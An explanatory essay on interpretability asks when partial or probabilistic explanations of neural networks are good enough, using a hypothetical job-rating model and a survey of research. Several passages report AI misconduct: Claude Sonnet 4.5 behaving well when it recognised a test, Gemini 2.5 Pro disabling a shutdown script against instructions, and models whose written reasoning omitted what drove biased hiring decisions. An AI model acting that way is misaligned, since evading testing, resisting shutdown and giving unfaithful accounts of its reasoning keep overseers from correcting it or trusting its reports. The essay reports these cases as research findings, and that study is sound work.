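# What interpretability is for, and when a probabilistic explanation of a neural network is good enough

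## Explanations of neural networks, and how they can be partial or probabilistic

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to find out what neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current AI systems. Developers write a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the network until its outputs are good enough, instead of writing the rules it follows. The resulting network can work very well even if nobody, including its developers, can explain how.

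An explanation of a network describes why the network behaves as it does on some range of inputs, and is simpler than the network itself. People want explanations for different purposes, such as repairing a fault, checking for discrimination or deciding whether to believe an answer. Almost no explanation of a large network is complete and exact, and explanations can fall short in several different ways that are easy to confuse.

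### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, which may represent the words of a text or the pixels of an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer with weight table W then turns the list h into ReLU(Wh), which is the input to the next layer. Each place in the list is a neuron, and the number in that place for a particular input is the neuron's activation. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations change with the input.

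A language model's parameters (the weights and a few other numbers that are fixed after training) start at random values. During training, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the model receives a snippet of text and predicts the next word, and a separate algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times.

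Most language models are transformers, a design with two main kinds of part. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, for instance from a name at the top of a letter to the last word of it. Blocks known as MLPs work on each position separately. Every part adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write as

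h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 stands for the input text in numerical form. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask how much any one part put into it.

Researchers can inspect all of these numbers. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and notes that the numbers still don't amount to an explanation. Size is one obstacle, since a large model can have trillions of parameters, but even small networks can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of explaining networks. One of them has only 432 parameters and picks out the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into it without fully understanding it, and the largest network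 they believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. Their standard for full understanding is demanding, since they want to derive the network's accuracy from its weights.

Anyone with a complete list of a network's weights can run it, even without an explanation of how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets the more useful aim of understanding the network's decision-making, which it defines as being able to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

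### A model that rates job applications

Suppose a company has a language model read job applications and rate each from 1 to 10. An engineer suspects that the model takes applicants' names into account and wants to stop it from doing so. An auditor asks whether ratings differ by sex. A recruiter must decide whether to accept the model's rating of 4 for one application. Each of them needs an explanation to support a decision or action, and that purpose may well determine what standard the explanation has to meet.

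The case is invented but close to practice. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen language models matched pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real job postings and asked for a yes or no to each candidate. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a résumé-screening experiment (sample of 528) in which people in the recruiter's role followed a biased model's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

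The recruiter, the engineer and the auditor want different things. Sharkey and colleagues trace one strand of interpretability research to the question of why a model made a particular decision, and another to the question of how a model solves a general class of problems. The recruiter is asking the first question, and the engineer is asking something like the second. The auditor can get quite far without answering either, by counting outcomes as Gao and colleagues did, though such a count can show that outcomes differ without explaining why.

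### Kinds of explanation

Input attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. For the recruiter's application, it might highlight the words "career break" and the applicant's first name. Barez and colleagues point out that these scores show which inputs matter but not what the network does with them.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the network's activations to predict some property, such as the applicant's sex. If the probe predicts the property accurately, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

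Researchers use sparse autoencoders because many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to approximate the activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, h(x) ≈ Σ α_i φ_i, where each φ_i is a direction and α_i is its strength on input x. These directions are called features. A person or another language model gives each feature a label, such as "female first names", after looking at the texts on which it is strong.

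A circuit is a subset of the network's components that a researcher claims carries out a particular task. The components can be attention heads, MLPs or features, and the circuit's description includes the connections between them. A circuit for names might consist of a few heads that carry information from the top of the application to the position where the rating appears, and an MLP that turns that information into a higher or lower number.

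Finally, we can ask the model for its reasons. The answer is in plain language and easy to get, but it is more output from the same network, so we need to check its faithfulness. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, regardless of how convincing it sounds. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined 63 résumés for which Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its hiring decision when they changed only the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender in these cases.

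### Testing a causal claim

Attribution scores, probes and circuits all suggest that some part of the network matters. Researchers test this by intervening, which means changing an internal quantity and observing what happens to the output.

Ablation is the blunter method. The engineer replaces a component's activation with zero or its average value, then runs the application again. If the rating changes, the component was affecting it.

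Activation patching is closer to a controlled experiment. The engineer takes two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, Susan or Peter. Suppose the model rates Susan's 5 and Peter's 6. The engineer runs the model on Peter's application and records the activations. Then she runs it on Susan's, but replaces one component's activation with the one recorded from Peter's. If Susan's rating rises to 6, that component carries the effect of the name, at least for this pair. If it stays at 5, she tries another component.

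Both methods can mislead. Quanta Magazine reports that after researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts sometimes take over its work, so an ablation that has no effect does not prove that the component was unused. The opposite error is also possible, because a crude intervention can break the model. To neutralise race and gender inside several models, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for each group, took the difference between the two averages as a direction u, and planned to zero the component of each activation along u. In preliminary tests, this left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They instead moved the component to the midpoint b between the two groups, replacing each activation v with v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u, where ⟨v, u⟩ is the component of v along u. The gaps in interview rates typically fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

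Even a clean result of this kind shows only that an intervention changes a behaviour. As Barez and colleagues put it, this is a much weaker claim than saying that someone has identified the mechanism behind the behaviour.

### Partial, probabilistic, uncertain and heuristic

A partial explanation covers only some of the behaviour or some of the mechanism. The engineer's circuit for names may be exactly right about how names affect ratings, but it doesn't explain the effects of work history, spelling or anything else. Karvonen and Marks found that models also inferred race from an affiliation with a historically Black college, so an engineer who explained and removed only the effect of names would leave the effect of that affiliation in place. Audits can be partial in the same way. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names against nameless copies and found that one model,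 Gemini-fast, rated both the male and the female versions of one résumé below the nameless copy. An audit that compared only men with women would miss this.

A probabilistic explanation is meant to hold for most inputs, or with a stated probability. Suppose f(x) is the model's output on application x and E(x) is the output the explanation predicts. The claim is then that E(x) = f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ when x is drawn from an input distribution D, which describes the possible applications and how often each occurs. A worst-case guarantee instead holds for every input in a stated set.

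In Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, for example, the model gave different answers to the man and the woman in 2,577 of 48,048 matched pairs. The statement "The applicant's sex makes no difference to the decision" was therefore true of 94.6% of pairs. The exceptions favoured the man in 1,750 pairs and the woman in 827, a net advantage to men of 1.92 percentage points across all pairs. The auditor cares about these exceptions, which the statement does not cover.

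The choice of D matters just as much. Karvonen and Marks found that Mistral Small 24B, an open model, favoured Black over White candidates by about 2 points on simple prompts. When they kept the same weights but added a real company's name, location and description of its culture to the prompts, the gap grew to 11 points.

An explanation can also be uncertain, meaning that the evidence does not settle whether it is true. Suppose the engineer claims that a particular attention head carries the applicant's sex to the rating in every application. Although the claim allows no exceptions, she may be only 80% confident of it after thirty patching runs. That 80% describes her evidence, whereas the 94.6% above described a set of applications. More experiments could raise her confidence to 99% or reduce it to zero without any change in the network. Gao and colleagues report a similar kind of uncertainty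 when they give a 95% confidence interval of 1.71 to 2.13 for their 1.92-point gap. The interval reflects how far off their estimate might be because they used a finite sample.

Sometimes more of the same evidence will not help to decide between explanations. If the women's names in the engineer's test set are all rarer than the men's, then "the model marks down women" and "the model marks down unfamiliar names" fit her results equally well, however many runs she adds. This is a problem of identifiability, because the available evidence fits several incompatible explanations. To tell them apart, she needs a different experiment, with rare men's names and common women's names.

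A heuristic estimate is a conclusion about how something probably behaves, reached by reasoning from its structure, without proving it or running the thing many times and counting the results. The main example in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) comes from number theory. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. Nobody can prove how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but if we know of no connection between the two events, we can provisionally treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. This gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N.

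The engineer can do the same. Suppose she works out from the weights that the name shifts the rating by a whole point in about 1 application in 100, and that 1 application in 50 is rated within a point of the cut-off for an interview. She knows nothing about how the two are related, so she multiplies them and estimates that the name decides the outcome in 1 application in 5,000. A colleague then points out that very short applications give the model little information besides the name, and that they also tend to be rated near the cut-off. The two events are therefore positively correlated, so she has to raise her estimate.

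Christiano and colleagues say that the probabilities inside the argument do not cover this sort of revision. Their reasoning, applied to x and x + 1, predicts with probability 1 that infinitely many such pairs are prime, and this prediction has to be revised once someone notices that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. So the engineer can't use a heuristic estimate of 1 in 5,000 to judge how confident to be in the estimate itself.

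For neural networks, the method is at an early stage. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that passes a summary of the activations (their averages, how they vary together, and higher-order terms) from layer to layer instead of running examples. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its estimates of the average output beat sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. However, those networks were untrained, with random weights. For its trained network of 432 parameters, ARC would consider even matching sampling a major breakthrough.

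### Where the probabilities come from

A network itself normally involves no chance, since the same weights and input give the same activations and scores. A language model's last layer assigns a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word), and chance enters when the surrounding software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how freely it draws, and at temperature zero it always takes the most probable word. Gao and colleagues used temperature zero, so their 5.4% figure means that GPT-3.5-turbo treated the man and woman differently in 5.4% of pairs, not that it had a 5.4% chance of doing so for any given pair.

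The company Thinking Machines Lab found that a commercial service's answers to the same query can vary even without random sampling, mainly because the number of requests a server processes together changes with its load (quoted in Willison, 2025). An auditor who queries a model over the internet would therefore benefit from repeating some queries.

With those exceptions, a probability in an explanation reflects either the range of inputs or somebody's ignorance, and the recruiter's case involves both. A rate of 94.6% describes a large set of applications. It becomes a probability for the one on her desk only because she does not know whether that one is an exception, and the right figure depends on what else she knows. If the vacancy is open only to the top tenth of candidates, a rate from ordinary vacancies may be badly off, since Karvonen and Marks saw gaps reappear when they added that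 condition. She could test the effect of the name without probabilities by running the application again under another one. That would show whether this change of name alters this rating, though not why the application got a 4.

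## Arguments that the purpose sets the standard

The recruiter, the engineer and the auditor ask different things about the same model, so an explanation that is good enough for one of them may be useless to another. Many researchers conclude that there is no such thing as a good explanation of a network in general, only a good explanation for some purpose. Their argument goes roughly like this:

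1. People ask for an explanation when the measurements they already have, such as the network's accuracy, leave out something they care about.
2. What the measurements leave out depends on what those people want to do.
3. An explanation is good enough when it fills that gap.
4. So what counts as good enough depends on what they want to do.

Some critics reply that people also want explanations out of curiosity, with no use in mind. Others hold that an explanation is good when it is true of the network, whatever its intended use.

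### What a network's score leaves out

Developers usually score a network by comparing its predictions with the right answers. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that they can do this for any model, even one that nobody can explain. He argues that people who still want an explanation must care about something the score does not measure. He traces the demand to a mismatch between what developers train a model to do and the consequences of its mistakes in the real world. One of his examples is hiring, where decisions should be productive, ethical and legal, but developers usually can't train a model directly on ethics or legality.

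Lipton finds five reasons people want interpretability: to trust a model, to form hypotheses about causes in the world, to know whether the model will work in new conditions, to get information that helps them make their own decisions, and to check that decisions are fair. Trust itself can mean different things. If it only means confidence that the model is usually right, a high accuracy score is enough and an explanation adds nothing. But a recruiter may also care which applications the model gets wrong. She loses nothing by relying on a model that errs only on applications she would also misjudge, but she should keep checking one that misjudges applications she would find easy.

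Lipton also describes a model, from a 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, who did die less often in the data because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Suppose someone accurately explains that the model predicts a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Whether that explanation is good enough depends on its purpose. It is enough for a statistician forecasting deaths under current practice. A doctor who wants to use the model to decide whom to treat first also needs to know why patients with asthma died less often, since acting on the prediction would take away the treatment that made it true. She could not learn this from more detail about the model's weights.

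### Problems that nobody can fully specify

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give some reasons to doubt that a single, very thorough explanation could serve all five aims at once. In their view, the need for explanation comes from an incomplete statement of the problem. Some systems, such as machines that sort letters by postal code, don't need an explanation, either because their mistakes have no serious consequences or because engineers have tested them so thoroughly that we trust them even though they are imperfect.

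Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. A tracking system's estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but its operators can quantify that uncertainty and use the figure in calculations. An employer who wants fair ratings faces incompleteness, because she can't list every way a rating might be unfair and so has no such figure to use. The probabilistic explanation that an applicant's sex makes no difference in 94.6% of pairs quantifies a risk the auditor had already thought of. It would not alert her to the effect of a historically Black college if she had never thought of it.

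They propose three ways of evaluating an explanation. In an application-grounded test, real users do the real task. For example, recruiters would assess applications with and without the explanation, and researchers would count the recruiters' mistakes. A human-grounded test gives people a simpler task, such as reading the explanation and an application and predicting the model's rating. In a functionally-grounded test, researchers use no human subjects and measure a stand-in for quality, such as how few features the explanation mentions. This is by far the cheapest method, but it is most appropriate after experiments with people have validated that kind of explanation.

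Doshi-Velez and Kim then suggest four factors that might make two tasks need similar explanations: whether the user wants the reasons for a single decision or a general pattern, which part of the problem is incomplete, how much time the user has, and how much she knows. The auditor may have weeks and wants to know about thousands of applications, so a document that satisfied her would be no use to the recruiter, who has a few minutes and one application.

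They call these suggestions hypotheses and describe a way to test them. Researchers would make a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method of explanation, and record in each cell how well people did the task with that method's help. If the same method worked best for every task, the purpose would make little practical difference. Filling in the table would be expensive because each cell requires an experiment in a real setting. In 2017, the dependence on purpose was a conjecture, though it had a good deal of intuitive support.

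### What a why-question asks for

Neither paper spells out how a purpose changes what an explanation has to contain. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen did this for scientific explanation in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Earlier accounts, such as Carl Hempel's, treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact. Van Fraassen added a third element, the context in which someone asks for the explanation.

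On his account a why-question has three parts, ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, the fact that needs explaining. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of consideration counts as an answer. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A is true and stands in the relation R to P and X. The wording usually leaves X and R unstated. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean why Adam ate it and not someone else, or why he ate an apple and not another fruit, and the answers have little in common.

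The recruiter's topic is that this application got a 4. Her contrast might be the 6 that would have earned an interview, and to her the relevant facts are those about the applicant that bear on the job. "The applicant has no experience in sales" is therefore the right kind of answer, while a description of an attention head is not, even if it is correct.

The engineer is asking why Susan's application got a 5 (the topic) rather than a 6 like Peter's (the contrast). The missing sales experience can't explain this, because the two applications differ only in the name. The engineer needs an explanation in terms of parts of the network she can change, and pointing to the attention head gives her that.

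The auditor asks why women's ratings are lower on average than men's. The facts relevant to her are those that help determine whether the difference is discrimination, such as whether the model responds to sex itself or to career breaks.

So the same true sentence can answer one person's question but not another's. This is a more exact version of the claim that the gap depends on the purpose, and it seems to me the best reason to accept that claim.

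Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen places no real limits on R, so almost any truth can count as explaining any other. An astrologer could choose a relation on which the positions of the planets explain the date of John F. Kennedy's death. The problem is practical for neural networks, because a company that sells the rating tool might treat as relevant whatever reassures recruiters. "She has no experience in sales" would then pass as an explanation of her rating of 4 even if her experience had no effect on it. To exclude such explanations, R must at least require that the rating depended on the thing cited, and whether it did is a fact about the network.

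### Conflicting purposes, and purposes that need no explanation

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, complain that many researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) never say what their explanations are for. They describe a typical paper that opens by calling networks black boxes, mentions trust or debugging, and moves on to a formalism and some pictures that look the way one would expect. The new method then outperforms others on a benchmark that its inventors made up. They also consider the reply that knowledge is purpose enough, and answer that only a purpose can connect these techniques with the real world as long as researchers have no agreed definition of explanation.

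Their best example is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose the model turns down an older applicant. If she wants to know how to succeed next time, the explanation should leave out her age, since she cannot become younger. If she wants to contest the decision, her age may be the most important thing to include, because it could reveal discrimination. The model, the application and the method are the same in both cases, but whether the explanation should include her age depends on her purpose. A longer explanation could give her both counterfactuals, but explanations have to be short, so there must be some basis for choosing what to include.

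Freiesleben and König require more of an explanation than that it suit its user. They distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it, and they credit this distinction to the philosopher Maya Krishnan. They say explanations should help people decide whether to trust a model, and they object to explanations that developers design to win trust.

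Krishnan's "Against Interpretability" (2020) takes the argument from purpose further. She argues that people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. If they can get that another way, they don't need an explanation, and by insisting on one they mistake one possible solution for the problem. The running example largely supports her. The auditor can count outcomes, as Gao and colleagues did. The recruiter can run the application again under another name. The engineer might delete the names before the model reads the applications.

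A direct test or fix only works for problems that someone has thought of, so the engineer's shortcut would leave the effect of college affiliations in place. Doshi-Velez and Kim partly agree with Krishnan, observing that researchers on fairness and privacy made rapid progress without interpretability once they had formal definitions of what they wanted. The disagreement is largely about how often people can state their aims that completely. People may come fairly close for a rating tool with a known list of protected characteristics, but doing so for a general-purpose chatbot looks hopeless.

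### Proxy tasks

The argument from purpose gained prominent support in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of networks' internal workings. The team, led by Neel Nanda, now works on specific problems that it thinks matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

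The team's experience with sparse autoencoders had much to do with this. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how closely an autoencoder reproduced a network's activations with a given number of active features. Some new designs reduced the error. An error of zero would have been wonderful, but the researchers could not say what a lower, non-zero error allowed anyone to do, or how low it had to be. They learned far more by trying to use the features. They had expected classifiers built on a few features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, and mostly they did not. But the features helped researchers notice things they had not been looking for, such as a hidden goal. This is one team's judgement of its own work, but I find it the most persuasive evidence on this side of the debate, because it shows that experienced researchers could learn very little from a measure of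 error until they had a use in mind.

Google DeepMind recommends that each project have a "North Star", meaning a goal that matters in the real world, and a proxy task, meaning an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince you that you had come closer to the goal.

The main example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted a direction in the activations that they associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind concludes that partial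 understanding was sufficient.

The explanation was sufficient for changing the model's behaviour, but the researchers also wanted to know how the model would behave when it did not suspect a test. The DeepMind team says in a footnote that the direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case the intervention would have produced the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check. Checking means learning more about what the direction represents, so measuring misbehaviour requires a better explanation than changing the model's behaviour does.

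At other times very little explanation is enough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. A DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and hypothesized that it was confused about whether finishing its task or shutting down came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always allowed it. Written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision, as it did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, but the team could use it to form a hypothesis because they could quickly test that hypothesis.

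Once people optimise for a proxy task, it tends to stop measuring what they care about, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss any strategic deception.

### Explanations that lead to action

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a similar standard for the whole field. They call work actionable if its insights guide actions towards goals outside interpretability, where an action is a decision that people would not otherwise have made. Work can be more or less actionable on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, so "This could inform safety research" scores low and an exact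 procedure for editing a model scores high. Validation is how well the researchers have shown that the action works.

They also distinguish five audiences:

| Audience | Example of an action | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for changing behaviour |
| Engineers who deploy a model | Fix failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
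| Experts in a field, such as doctors | Check the model's reasoning; improve their own procedures | Explanations in terms of that field |
| End users | Accept or override an output | A broad rationale in everyday terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

The table is a useful start, but an audience can have more than one purpose. Our auditor needs only a summary of the whole system to report that women get lower ratings. If the company replies that its model marks down unfamiliar names, not women, she needs an explanation that lets her tell the two apart, which is closer to what the table lists for engineers.

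A more basic difficulty is that the definition, read strictly, can count a false explanation as actionable and a true one as not. Suppose the engineer thinks a certain direction in the activations represents unfamiliar names, when it really represents sex. If she removes it and the gap in ratings disappears, her false explanation has led to a concrete action that worked. Now suppose she instead correctly finds that the name has no effect. She leaves the model as it was, so her true explanation leads to no action.

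Orgad and colleagues guard against this to some extent. Their criteria for work that modifies a model include faithfulness, which they test by intervening on the components named in the explanation and checking that the predicted changes occur while unrelated behaviour stays the same. They also want researchers to compare their methods with prompting and fine-tuning (further training), which often steer a model better. But faithfulness is then a separate requirement, and an explanation's usefulness does not establish it.

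### The case for curiosity

Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) answered the DeepMind team with a story about glass. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, had learned to make lenses for spectacles, which let people with poor eyesight keep working. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it the next year and raised the magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators saw the military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed his telescope at the sky, although nobody had a practical reason to do so, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. This gave him direct evidence in the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun.

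Bau, who runs a laboratory in the field, thinks AI has put us in a similar position by giving people, for the first time, a second example of intelligence, and one they can take apart. He thinks questions about what thinking, belief and meaning are might become scientific questions, and he would pursue them even without a practical reason. A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them, and that they might never have started if they had considered only plans that would produce useful results within ten years.

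Galileo's story is rather weak evidence about how to do research, because he is a famous success and the story doesn't show how many curious people found nothing. Still, the history of interpretability offers Bau some support. He cites a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues, on locating and editing facts in a language model, as an example of research into fundamental questions. Orgad and colleagues cite work by the same group that year as a model of actionable research. They add that it drew on an earlier account of how MLPs store information, which recommended no specific action when it came out. Requiring immediate usefulness would have excluded that earlier account.

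None of the pragmatists proposes such a rule. Orgad and colleagues say that exploratory research is essential. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They claim that the field already has plenty and that the next researcher should favor directed work. This disagreement is about how to divide researchers' time, and one can take either side without deciding what makes an explanation good enough.

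The story of Galileo may even support the argument from purpose. A reader objected that Galileo had not acted out of idle curiosity, because he had long been working on the great questions of his day. Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others and revised his text. So Galileo was trying to find something out, and this determined how good his lenses had to be, since reading glasses would not have shown him the moons of Jupiter. The story does count against the idea that every worthwhile explanation must support some practical decision.

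### The explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a deeper challenge to the idea that purpose sets the standard. According to their Explanatory View, a network that performs well on new inputs has learned regularities in its training data, which now exist as structure inside it. Its steps from input to output already explain the output, and the researcher's job is to extract that explanation. They call the ideal version the ur-explanation. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation, regardless of whether it is for the recruiter or the auditor.

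This lets them separate two properties that researchers often conflate. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match too. If the model really marks down unfamiliar names, then "the model marks down women" has behavioural but not explanatory faithfulness on the engineer's test set of rare women's names, and it will mispredict the model's outputs for women with common names.

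Ayonrinde and Jaburi think any purely behavioural account can fail in this way. A network has too many possible inputs to list, so such an account must either leave some out or group them together, and we should not expect it to hold for unfamiliar inputs. If they are right, their argument is a serious reply to Krishnan, whose alternatives to explanation are mostly tests of behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for ur-explanations by adapting an old argument about science. Many philosophers hold that our best theories must be roughly true, because otherwise their success at predicting new things would be a miracle. Networks also succeed at predicting new things, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that the networks' internal representations probably correspond to something real. They then apply the same argument to researchers' explanations. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations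 at each layer, including under interventions, it would be a miracle if it did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

This gives us some reason to think that networks contain structure worth finding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but I think their argument fails to show this. Two different explanations might both predict the activations well, and then neither success would look like a miracle. A physicist can predict how a gas behaves from its temperature and pressure or from the motion of its molecules, and those two explanations are at least compatible. If a network had two incompatible explanations that did equally well, it would be misleading to talk about "the" explanation inside it.

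### Whether the two sides conflict

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness by comparing activations. Let h_i(x) be the network's activations at layer i on input x, and let s_i(x) be the activations that the explanation predicts there. The explanation is faithful over an input distribution D to the extent that s_i(x) closely matches h_i(x) at every layer. To turn this into a standard that an explanation can pass or fail, somebody has to fill in the details, for example by requiring that

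the average of d(s_i(x), h_i(x)) over inputs x from D is at most ε, for every layer i,

where d is a measure of distance and ε is the largest error allowed. The network does not determine D, d or ε. An auditor who wants to cover every vacancy needs a wider D than an engineer repairing the tool for one employer. If ratings near the interview cut-off matter most, d should give more weight to errors that affect them. Once someone has made these choices, however, the network alone determines whether the explanation passes.

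Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept most of this. They write that the ideal explanation depends on what people want to do with it, and that someone who wants guarantees about a critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to make crude interventions. They also acknowledge that a faithful explanation is not necessarily a good one. A complete record of the network's calculations on one input matches every activation exactly, and even proves what the network outputs for that input, but it is far too long to help anyone understand the network.

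On the other side, Freiesleben and König insist on the actual reasons for a decision, and the DeepMind team treats a correct prediction about an intervention as a legitimate proxy task. The two sides are therefore closer than they appear. The purpose determines the question and how precise the answer must be, but whether an answer is true depends on the network. The third step of the argument at the start of this section therefore needs a small correction. An explanation is good enough when it fills the gap with something true of the network, to the precision that the purpose requires.

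One disagreement remains, over whether an explanation has to match the network at every layer. An auditor who only wants to report a gap needs no match inside the network, while an engineer needs one at the component she means to edit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reply that an explanation of the mechanism is more likely to hold on untried inputs, which are the ones that matter for many purposes. The DeepMind team expected something similar of its classifiers and was mostly disappointed. That result does not settle the question, because sparse autoencoders reproduce activations with considerable error and are therefore much less faithful than the explanations Ayonrinde and Jaburi have in mind. But anyone who asks for a match at every layer when the purpose does not obviously require it still has to show that the extra detail improves predictions.

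## Calculating the standard from the purpose

If the purpose of an explanation sets its standard, we should be able to turn what the engineer, the auditor or the recruiter wants to do into a number that the explanation has to reach. That requires measuring how wrong the explanation is about the things that matter for the purpose, then working out how much error or doubt is acceptable for that purpose.

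### Measuring the error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general method for the measurement. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using a standard analysis, found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

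The paper treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in that people can consult instead of the network. Anyone who wants to judge a surrogate has to choose:

- **μ**, a distribution over questions about the network, which fixes what the explanation has to answer and how much each question counts. One question might be what rating an application gets, and another what rating it would get if a certain attention head's activation were zero.
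- **E**, the class of explanations allowed, such as all circuits with at most five heads.
- **D**, an error measure that compares the explanation's answer with the network's.

The error of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions:

L(e) = average of D(N(q), S_e(q)) over questions q drawn from μ,

where N(q) is the network's true answer to question q and S_e(q) is the answer that the explanation predicts.

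Suppose the engineer claims that the name affects the rating only through a single attention head. She wants to know what rating results when she patches that head on an application chosen at random from the employer's files. The explanation predicts the rating exactly in 160 of 200 trials and is off by one point in the other 40, so its average error is 0.2 points.

The residual risk is the smallest error that any explanation in E can achieve. If the engineer has tried every head and none has an error below 0.2, she has to allow other kinds of explanation, such as pairs of heads, to do better. If she has tried only a few heads, 0.2 is an upper limit on the residual risk. Allowing more explanations can't raise the residual risk, but it makes it more likely that several incompatible explanations will fit equally well.

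The formula allows a company to choose questions on which its preferred explanation does well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* only requires researchers to report their choices, so that readers can see, for example, that E was a short list of candidates.

### Three people, three sets of choices

For the hiring model, the choices might look like this:

| | Questions (μ) | Explanations allowed (E) | Error measure (D) |
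|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | What rating results from changing a given component, on this employer's usual applications? | Sets of components small enough to edit | Difference in rating points |
| Auditor | How far do interview rates differ when only the applicant's sex changes, for each type of vacancy? | A gap for each type of vacancy | Difference between the stated and true gaps, in percentage points |
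| Recruiter | What rating would this application get if one fact about the applicant were different? | One or two sentences about the applicant | 1 if the predicted rating falls on the wrong side of the interview cut-off, otherwise 0 |

The auditor's explanation is little more than a list of measurements. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) supports this approach. It treats explanations as statistics that summarise a complicated function, and argues that anyone who already has a statistic for fairness should use it instead of trying to infer fairness from a general-purpose explanation. A general-purpose attribution method can give an applicant's sex a score of zero even when the model discriminates.

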